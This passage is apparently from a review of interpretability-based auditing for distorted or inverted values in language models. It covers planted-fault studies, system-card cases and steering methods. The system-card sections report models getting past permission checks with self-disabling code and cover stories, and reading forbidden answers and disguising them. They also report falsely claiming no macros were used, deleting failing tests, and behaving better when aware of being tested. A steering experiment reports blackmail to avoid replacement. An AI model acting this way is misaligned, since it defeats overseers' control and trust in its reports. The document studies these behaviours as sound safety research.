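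Better agents might close much of this gap. Haiku 4.5 is weak by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve. But the last explanation is the most worrying for near misses, because an auditor looking for an inverted value would have plenty of evidence that the model represents the value, and would need to consider that the sign might be wrong.

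### The traces of narrow training

Planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on unrelated text.

Their method compares a model before and after the extra training. They ran both versions on 10,000 random pieces of web text and recorded the activations for the first five tokens of each. For every position they averaged the difference:

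δ = (activation after training) − (activation before training)

Suppose a model's activations are lists of three numbers, and they average (1, 0, 2) on the opening words of random web pages. Someone then trains the model to love cats, and the average becomes (1, 3, 2). The difference is (0, 3, 0). If that direction stands for cats, the model now represents cats slightly, no matter what it reads.

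One of the 33 models in the study had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated its δ into words, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added δ to the models' activations to exaggerate the effects of training. With δ added, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about tripling your risk and high-growth stocks.

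An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. Without asking any questions, it identified the subject for 82%. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions.

The 91% figure reflects a low threshold, since it counts every answer that a grader scored at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model trained on bad medical advice, an agent could get a 2 by working out that the training was about medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. The agent with the activation results scored 4 or higher on only 30% of models, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

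Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation along δ with its value before training. The models got worse at predicting their special training text, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text, as we would expect from overfitting.

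Mixing unrelated text into the training greatly weakened the traces, though one of the models then learned its planted facts less well. Ordinary chat-assistant training, which covers a huge range of subjects, left few or no traces. If a developer accidentally distorted a value, it would probably happen during such broad training, so the distortion might leave far fewer traces than a planted love of cats.

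### Same fault, different training

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much an audit's success depends on how the fault was planted. They used 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easy those models were to interpret therefore didn't simply reflect how often they showed the quirk.

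Training methods differed greatly in how hard their models were to audit. Their ranking also changed with the quirk and the base model, so no method was reliably easy or hard to audit. But one method usually produced models that were among the hardest. It adds the quirk during a late stage of the model's original training, rather than afterward, by editing some of the training examples or adding new ones. Of the seven methods, this is the closest to how a model might pick up a fault by accident.

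Quirks also tended to be hard to detect in models that had learned them from another model. The researchers had a model with a quirk produce ordinary-looking conversations, then trained a different model, the student, on them. Activation oracles revealed the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these students, compared with 41.1% for models that had learned it from the researchers' own data. One possible reason is that the researchers' data had an odd style, which left detectable traces in the models trained on it but not in the students. AI developers often train models on the output of other models, so a distorted value could spread the same way.

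Szablewski and colleagues added as much unrelated text as quirk-related text, but this didn't reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the unrelated text made the quirk harder to read in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found.

The tools did best when the auditor could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural version to compare against. If a model acquired a value gradually, there may be no earlier version that clearly lacks it.

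The study's models are tiny, with about a billion parameters each, and a planted trait such as a fondness for submarines isn't a goal. Still, the study shows that a success rate from one set of planted faults can't be applied to another set, let alone to a fault that nobody planted.

### Damaged models

Realistic faults aren't always harder to detect. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers often damage a model while planting a fault in it, and that the damage can make an audit misleadingly easy or hard. Researchers had trained one earlier set of models to answer only "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to buy a car. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reasons, so an auditor's failure with it would have shown little about auditing.

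They propose three standards. The model should reliably show the planted behaviour, it should keep its general abilities, and its writing and activations should look natural. To meet all three, they blend the trained model with the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained)

W is the set of numbers that make up the model, and q ranges from 0 for the original model to 1 for the fully trained one. In one example, the planted bias stayed at full strength as q fell from 1 to 0.8, while the model's medical knowledge and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the original's. A fault can therefore remain just as strong while the model otherwise looks more like a healthy one.

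Wang and colleagues planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. The models leaned towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, towards aggressive treatment for young patients, or towards low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models three times each. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least. White-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without white-box tools, the auditor's success depended heavily on how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

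The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge. On one question, the only relevant words it produced from a less accurate model's activations were words for the patient's ethnicity. From a more accurate model's activations, it also produced "minimal" and "minimizing", which show what the model does with the ethnicity. By contrast, the lens revealed less about the gender bias in models that were better at chatting.

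Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in general chat data to remove unnatural traces. In every comparison they made, the chat data left its own traces in the models' reasoning, such as bullet points. Minder and colleagues had recommended adding as much unrelated data as possible, so researchers have conflicting advice on how to build a fair test.

### Faults that nobody planted

Testing the tools on natural behaviour is a more direct way to find out whether they work on it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of odd behaviours that nobody had trained the models to show.

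In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function that picks a random number. The function takes two inputs, named "max" and "min", and for the inputs 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The input names caused this error, which fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30 when an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

Experiments like this gave the researchers a set of questions with known answers. They showed other AI agents the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents had only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

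None of the three tools helped. The result was the same with agents built on models from three different companies, and an overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings didn't change it.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A planted fault tends to show up as a concept that is out of place, like cats in a text about tax law, so an auditor can look for it. A natural fault usually involves concepts that belong in the conversation. Gemma's activations would be expected to represent input names and number ranges, since the user had asked about both. The fault was in the relationship between them, which the tools' output almost never described. The researchers found explicit causal claims in the sentence-writing tool's output in only 0.6% of the cases where the change to the prompt mattered.

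An inverted value could activate the same concepts as the intended one. Suppose two AI medical assistants both represent a patient's pain, one to relieve it and the other to prolong it. The list of active concepts could be "pain, patient, dosage" for both. The assistants would differ in how the patient's pain affects the dose they choose.

The experiment didn't allow steering or any other intervention on the model's internals, because that would have come close to directly running the test whose result the agent was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find relationships, but it doesn't show whether changing activations would work better. Testing the sign of a value calls for changing them anyway.

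### Objectives with a direction

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) avoids the problem of missing relationships by describing what training pushes a model to do more of. Its method, Obj-Disco, looks at a model's answers at several points during training and tries to explain the scores they received.

It assumes that the reward for an answer is roughly a weighted sum:

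reward ≈ w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₖoₖ

Each o is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer meets one objective, written in plain English, and each w is that objective's weight. A language model proposes objectives, focusing on the prompts where the current list explains the reward worst. Obj-Disco keeps the proposal that improves the explanation most, provided that several other models can score it consistently from its description and that the scores follow a steady trend through training. It then looks for the next objective.

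Chen and colleagues tried this on a reward model that was meant to make a chatbot more helpful. In one trial, the objectives included one the chatbot's developers would want, "Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses" (weight 0.35), and one that would alarm them, "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (weight 0.08). The method found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. Showing a language model a sample of the answers and asking it for objectives never found one.

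The wording of these objectives shows the direction of the change. When Obj-Disco uses a weighted sum, it allows only positive weights, so if training makes a model less polite, the change has to be described as an increase in something like rudeness. This makes inversions easier to spot, because a reader could easily mistake a weight of −0.3 on "compassion" for 0.3 but would be unlikely to overlook "increase cruelty".

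Chen and colleagues say that a decrease in any objective can be reworded as an increase in its opposite, but a fall in compassion could mean either indifference or cruelty. On a compassion scale from 0 to 1, an indifferent answer and a cruel one might both score 0. These are the two cases an auditor most needs to separate, because an AI that stops caring about people is much closer to a wide miss, while one that wants to hurt them is an inversion. To tell them apart, the method would have to propose cruelty as a separate objective.

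The method also needs the training rewards and saved copies of the model from different stages, which outsiders rarely have. It describes what the training rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned. It relies on language models to propose the objectives and score the answers, and such models can attach qualities to ordinary words that people don't expect, as the "enthusiastic" articles by Llama 3 showed. With examples chosen by Obj-Disco, human readers picked the right objective out of four only 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

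### Planted faults that resemble near misses

Several of the behaviours in AuditBench are distortions of something good. One model puts so much weight on animal welfare that it withholds information from users who might harm animals. Another becomes more and more protective of the dignity of inanimate objects. A third secretly steers conversations to make users emotionally attached to it.

The model that defends objects has the right attitude but is mistaken about what deserves moral concern, which it extends to things that can't suffer. MisconfiguredMinds has a related fault, since it builds minds on a mistaken idea of what makes a mind happy. The two cases differ enormously in scale, but in both, an auditor who finds that a concern exists still has to check its content.

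The agent found the animal welfare model's behaviour in 60 of 64 runs just by chatting with it. This suggests that audits can catch distortions that show up in ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a distortion that appeared only when a system gained new powers, such as the ability to build minds.

None of the 14 behaviours is a reversed concern for welfare. Neither are the cake, food and submarine quirks or the medical biases, although a doctor who gives some patients too little medicine could cause pain. The closest cases in these studies are the models that Minder and colleagues examined after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. This training also made the models misbehave more generally. They give harmful answers where a good assistant would help, as an inverted assistant might. But a model could learn to write bad advice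 as a style, which isn't the same as caring about people's health and working against it. The agents reliably noticed the misaligned training or strange behaviour in three of six such models from the activation differences alone.

Sabotage is another partial comparison, since a saboteur works against something its makers want. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. The harmless models were needed because an auditor who accused every model would also have caught every saboteur. But unlike these overt saboteurs, a model might learn to hide its goals from auditors and their tools.

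A closer test for inversion would need two models that respond to the same value in opposite ways. For example, one might try to relieve a user's distress and the other to deepen it, though both recognize it equally well. The auditor would have to identify which model was trying to relieve the distress, and would get no credit for reporting that both models represent it.

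## Reading frontier models before release

When a company prepares to release a new model, nobody has planted a fault in it, so nobody can tell an auditor whether her findings are correct. Anthropic publishes a report, called a system card, with each major Claude model. Its 2026 cards describe what its researchers saw when they looked inside models whose faults they didn't know in advance.

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Its later models come in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. Version 5 appeared in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. Anthropic's reports cover only its own models, so they don't show how closely OpenAI or Google DeepMind look inside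 theirs before release.

### Monitoring during training

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview's layers. They also built concept directions for emotions and for personality traits such as caution. Another tool, the activation verbalizer, is an earlier version of the model that they trained to describe a single activation in plain English. It resembles the activation oracles from the auditing experiments. Its descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so the researchers trusted them most when the same concept appeared across several tokens.

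The researchers used the autoencoder to monitor the model during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. They found features for a list of worrying concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). They periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was, for example, only reading about deception or writing a story about it, and read the most worrying of the rest.

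One flagged transcript came from a task with a bug. The model had to delete files as part of a code change but had no tool for doing so, so it emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, and anyone checking only the result would probably have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, while it represented doing so as wrong, might make it more likely to ignore other instructions. Training could damage a value in this way without any single answer looking bad.

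Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, so reading activations has already affected how a frontier model was made. But Anthropic never used the features as a training signal. If training had rewarded low readings on the guilt feature, the model could have learned to keep those readings low while still emptying files.

### A search for credentials

One case in the Mythos Preview card includes both an odd behaviour and a test of its cause. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it and said so. The user replied that the model had managed it before.

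The model then searched the computer for access keys. It read the source code that handled credentials in its sandbox, the restricted environment it was running in. Finally, it tried to pull keys out of the live memory of the program supervising it.

A feature related to security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the running programs, and grew stronger as it scanned their memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model suggested tools for copying a program's raw memory. The verbalizer's output described an attempt to extract secrets and included the words "longshot" and "risky". Two other features may explain why the model kept going. One for persisting after failure was active after each error, and one that responds to phrases like "jackpot" grew stronger as the model made partial progress. Anthropic guesses that the drive to finish the user's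 task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. Its researchers found that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe or out of bounds, but found no clear evidence that it knew it was doing wrong.

The evidence above is only correlational, so the researchers tested for cause by rerunning the episode many times while steering the model with the risky-code feature. Adding a moderate amount of the feature strongly suppressed the search, because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to go on. If the feature stood for an attraction to risky code, adding it should have made the model search harder. Subtracting the feature also reduced the search, but without the refusals. The model went about the task by ordinary means, apparently without considering a search of memory.

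In some other episodes, adding a moderate amount of such a feature increased the bad behaviour, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic thinks these features represent both the idea of an act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval comes out only when a lot of the feature is added. The ten emotion directions most similar to the risky-code feature fit this explanation, since they all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions. But even the closest, such as "hateful" and "disgusted", had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

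This complicates using steering to test a value's sign. Suppose an auditor steers a model with a feature for cruelty. The model might become crueller at a low strength and refuse to hurt anyone at a high one, so she would need to try a range of strengths. She also could not safely assume that a pleasant-sounding direction has pleasant effects, since steering Mythos Preview towards peaceful and relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common.

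### Signs of concealment

In two sessions, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then covered it up. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It got around this by inserting code into a configuration file, where the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave a plausible reason for this, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. At the same time, features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

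In the second session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so this was probably an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information then became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion. The internal readings were mainly useful as evidence that the model had not gone looking for the answer. They were hardly needed to catch the cheating, because the model had written that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

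Anthropic hasn't seen this kind of cover-up in the final version. But in rare cases during training, the verbalizer also picked up reasoning about a grader that appeared nowhere in the model's text. In one case, the model had to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts), used them anyway, and put a line at the top of its code saying it hadn't. The verbalizer described the line as a trick to get past automatic checks. In another, the model deleted a test file that its own changes had broken. The verbalizer mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for one. The researchers suspect the autoencoder was too small to learn such a feature. They didn't test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did in either case.

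Sometimes the tools appear to give conflicting evidence about motive. A safety filter once blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it when starting the program. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as a legitimate way to meet a legitimate request. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected that the model was getting around a check, not that it believed doing so was wrong. Karvonen and colleagues found the same weakness in the tools they tested.

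### Awareness of being tested

An AI with inverted values might behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested, so auditors want to know when a model suspects this and whether the suspicion changes its behavior. The model may mention the suspicion. If it shows only in the activations, researchers call it unverbalized evaluation awareness.

For Mythos Preview, the researchers removed automated audits that openly mentioned testing, then applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies in the rest. They found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. In most of that last group, the model hadn't mentioned this awareness. When Anthropic's staff used its coding tool for ordinary work, the researchers found awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 replies. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly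 with the verbalizer, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the tool.

In one audit, the model played an assistant at a credit union. A user asked to add a beneficiary to her accounts and hinted that she might be planning to end her life. The model noticed and gently offered a crisis line number. Nothing it wrote treated the conversation as a test, but the verbalizer's output described "an AI safety test scenario". The reply was right, but it doesn't show what the model would have said to someone it believed was real.

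To investigate that question, the researchers suppressed the awareness. They used pairs of prompts to build three directions, which represented recognizing a test, having one's output monitored, and behaving differently when observed. During audits, they subtracted each direction from the model's activations at a tenth of an average activation's size, about the largest size that didn't make the model produce strange text. As a control, they steered with irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

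When steering suppressed its awareness of being tested, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any steering. This is fairly good evidence that the early version of Mythos Preview wasn't hiding a very different character during tests. It isn't conclusive, because such mild steering may weaken the model's suspicion that it is being tested without removing it.

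Later models seem to be more aware of tests, and their written reasoning has become harder to rely on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model was aware of being tested or graded at significant rates, and did not always verbalize it. Awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The model's reasoning was also denser and contained more jargon than its predecessors'. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at carrying out secret side tasks. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

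For version 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a particular choice it made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 35% for version 5.1. Such a link doesn't establish that the model would have chosen differently without the suspicion, or whether the different choice would have been worse. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

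*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small outside experiment suggesting that the effect can be large. peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of attempts to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. Still, this pattern would make a model look better to an auditor than it is.

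### What decided the releases

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, not because of anything in its activations. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company held its first 24-hour alignment review, which the model passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use.

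When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its public statement on alignment cited an automated behavioural assessment that found about as little misalignment as in Claude Opus 4.8. But interpretability work found that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that its internals indicated it was aware they were transgressive. Anthropic nevertheless rated the overall alignment risk as very low.

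In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported an example of such recklessness. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

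By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Some of those incidents had come to light in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a testing partner told Claude models they were in a simulation but accidentally connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. The company found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The awareness of wrongdoing that interpretability had found in June also suggested a higher risk, but Anthropic changed the rating only after the real incidents.

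Even with thorough internal readings, people would still have to judge how risky a model is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards on his blog, tentatively accepts the low rating for version 5.2. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he describes decisions about how to classify each new model's risks as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

### Single actions and lasting goals

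Almost everything the internal methods found concerns a single action, such as searching for credentials or deleting a test. A lasting goal, by contrast, would have to guide many actions in different situations, including ones where nobody had asked for such actions.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it doesn't believe the model has dangerous coherent goals. Its reasons are mostly about behaviour. Earlier Claude models were heavily used and poor at keeping secrets, so if they had been pursuing such goals, warning signs should have appeared, and none did. Monitoring of Mythos Preview's training also found no unexpected goals. Anthropic cites white-box work as further reassurance about recent models, but says it has done only a limited amount.

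That conclusion is about the absence of one kind of fault and doesn't establish that the model has the right values. Neither the April documents nor the summaries of the June and September cards claim that anyone has verified their models' values. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by essentially all available measures, but warns that its methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems.

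The risk update also focuses on a danger rather different from a near miss. It mainly covers models that sabotage or manipulate the organization using them, and it explicitly excludes "honest mistakes". If an AI sincerely tried to create happy minds but got them wrong, as in MisconfiguredMinds, its failure might look more like an honest mistake than sabotage.

One of the possible causes Anthropic lists, proxy misalignment, does fit a distortion well. Each training example looks harmless, but together the examples teach the model the wrong lesson. Anthropic accepts that this is harder to detect in training than a directly rewarded fault, but expects it to do less harm because it sees no reason why such a fault would make a model strategic or secretive at current levels of ability. That seems reasonable for a coding assistant, but in a system with the power to build minds, a distorted value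 could do enormous harm without any strategy or secrecy.

Tracing a lasting tendency back through training was difficult. The researchers collected transcripts in which Mythos Preview misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the finished model continue from there. The finished model cheated at tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but deceived and destroyed things slightly less. The researchers mostly failed to explain these changes by looking at features, partly because the same feature often had different effects on behaviour at different points in training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, because it found examples where training had directly rewarded the behaviour. If a feature's effect can change during training, an auditor who has checked the sign of a value in one version of a model can't assume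 that the sign is the same in the next.

The recurring fault in these models is overeagerness. Anthropic's monitoring found version 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions examined, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. This resembles a mild distortion rather than an inversion, because the model was still working towards what the user had asked for but gave too little weight to what the user would forbid.

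Anthropic's card for version 5.2 comes closer to testing for lasting goals. According to Mowshowitz's outline, it includes a goal-guarding evaluation, which tests whether a model tries to protect its goals from being changed by training. Such a test can provide evidence that a goal persists, but a model could guard either a good goal or a bad one, so an auditor would still have to find out what the goal was.

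## Editing a value inside a model

A developer who found a reversed or distorted value in a model could discard the model, retrain it, or try to correct the value by editing the model's internal representation of it. Such an edit uses the same concept directions that probes use. A probe measures how far an activation lies along a direction, and an edit moves the activation along it.

### The steering rule

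A concept direction is usually the difference between two average activations:

v = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

Researchers often rescale v to a length of 1, which leaves its direction unchanged. Steering replaces the activation h at some layer with

h′ = h + αv

and the later layers work from h′ instead of h. A positive α strengthens the concept, a negative α weakens it, and a larger α in either direction has more effect. If α is too small, nothing noticeable happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The useful range depends on how long the model's activations are, so Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, set α as a multiple of their average length.

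Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers, and a researcher wants to make the model less hostile. Hostile texts average (4, 5) and friendly ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and rescaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The model is about to answer a rude customer, and its activation is h = (2, 1). Its reading for hostility is

(0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) = 2

The model also represents bluntness, along the direction (1, 0), so the reading for bluntness is just the first number in the activation.

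| Edit | New activation | Hostility | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 2v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Subtract 4v | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | −0.4 |

The researcher didn't mean to change bluntness, but the two directions partly overlap, so each v she subtracts also lowers the bluntness reading by 0.6. After she subtracts 4v, both readings are negative, and the model might tell the customer whatever he wants to hear. The reading for a concept at right angles to v, such as one along (0.8, −0.6), would not change.

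In a real model, the direction v may itself be a mixture. Hiramatsu and colleagues broke down a direction built from medical research questions and found separate parts for cell signalling, treatments, diseases and references to studies. A direction built from unsafe answers contained a part for declining requests, which worked against the rest of the direction.

### Temporary and lasting edits

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. As soon as the developer stops adding αv, the model behaves as it did before.

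A developer can also remove a direction altogether by subtracting whatever amount of it is present:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h · v is the probe's reading. For the activation (2, 1), removal is the same as subtracting 2v. But an activation with a reading of 5 would lose 5v, and one with a reading of 1 would lose v. Subtracting a fixed 2v from those two would leave readings of 3 and −1. Removal always leaves a reading of 0, so it can't push a concept past neutral at that layer. But it might do other damage. A model with no representation of cruelty wouldn't be cruel on purpose, but it might also fail to recognize cruelty when a user describes being beaten by her husband.

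Removing a direction can also help show whether a model mixes up concepts. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good. It removed a morality direction from several models and measured how well the models' ratings on five tasks still matched the correct ones.

Training changes the weights, so its effects last and carry over to every copy of the model. Steering and removal can influence what training does. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a method that removes an unwanted concept from the activations during training, so that training can't use it, and stops removing it once the model is in use.

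### Steering with emotions

The study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model tended to prefer activities with high "blissful" readings. That correlation doesn't show that the readings influenced its choices. To test whether they did, Sofroniew and colleagues split the 64 activities into two equal groups. They steered the model while it read the activities in one group, at a strength of half the length of an average activation, and left the other group alone. Then they had the model choose between every pair again.

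Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points would raise the model's chance of choosing an activity over some alternative from 50% to about 77%, and a loss of 303 would lower it from 50% to about 15%. These effects are large, but a gain of 212 points would still leave defrauding elderly people, which originally scored 583, far below formatting data into tables, which scored 1,374.

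The researchers repeated the experiment with 35 emotions. The more closely an emotion's probe readings had tracked the model's preferences, the more steering with that emotion changed those preferences (a correlation of 0.85). For this model and these emotions, probe readings therefore predicted the effect of an edit well.

These choices were hypothetical, and the model answered only "A" or "B". Sofroniew and colleagues also steered an early, unreleased version of the model in a test where it could do harm. The model handles email for a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. (The released version rarely does this.) Adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" led to some extreme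 responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

More steering didn't always produce more of the same behaviour. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but adding a large amount made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

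The researchers found a similar pattern with programming tasks that had impossible requirements. Adding "desperate" made the model cheat on the tests more often, and adding "calm" made it cheat less. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's text filled with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. A developer who relied on reading that reasoning might not notice that an edit had made the model behave worse.

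Changing desperation, which is an emotion rather than a value, was enough to change how often the model blackmailed and cheated. Nobody told it to care less about honesty or about the executive. An auditor who checked only the directions that represent values could miss a change like this.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and Jack Lindsey, who both worked on the emotion study, had earlier helped develop persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination (making things up) and "evil". *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests one of its uses. A researcher writes some instructions that make a model display the trait and others that make it display the opposite. The model answers the same kinds of questions under both, and the researcher uses another model to discard answers that don't fit.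 The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

Developers can subtract the persona vector for a bad trait while the model is in use. They can also add the vector during training, a method called preventative steering. If the training data contains some malicious answers, ordinary training adjusts the weights until the model is malicious enough to predict those answers well. If the developer adds the "evil" vector throughout training, the activations already contain the trait, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. *Inoculation Adapters* describes this as supplying a constant "dose". The developer stops adding the vector when training ends, and the model should then lack most of the trait.

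In a simplified case, a model has an "evil" reading of 0, and training on the data would raise it to 3. If the developer adds 3v during training, training doesn't push the weights either way, and the reading returns to 0 when she stops adding it. If she adds 5v, the reading is 2 higher than the data would make it, so training pushes the weights 2 in the opposite direction, and the model ends up at −2 when she stops.

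Grant and colleagues found evidence of this opposing push in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the direction in which each training example would move the model's activations. The malicious data pushed activations towards "evil" without the added vector and away from "evil" with it. They found the same reversal for all six traits they tried, and for "evil" in three other models. The opposing push doesn't fully explain why preventative steering works, because steering still gave some protection when they cancelled this part of the training signal.

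The model answered 20 questions ten times each, and another model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. After training on intensely malicious data, the average score was 91.7 without preventative steering and 33.3 with it. After training on milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. The steering vector's direction mattered, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

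Preventative steering can also reduce a trait the model already has. The researchers trained a model that was already very evil on more malicious data, and its evil score finished 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it. Putting the trait in a prompt during training instead protected a fresh model about as well, but lowered the already evil model's score by only 0.7 points.

The protection also interferes with harmless learning. In one version of the malicious data, every answer was in capital letters, and an ideal method would have let the model learn the capitals without the malice. An unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for a protected one. Stronger steering removed nearly all the evil but also kept the model from learning the capitals.

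### Limiting an edit to the inputs that need it

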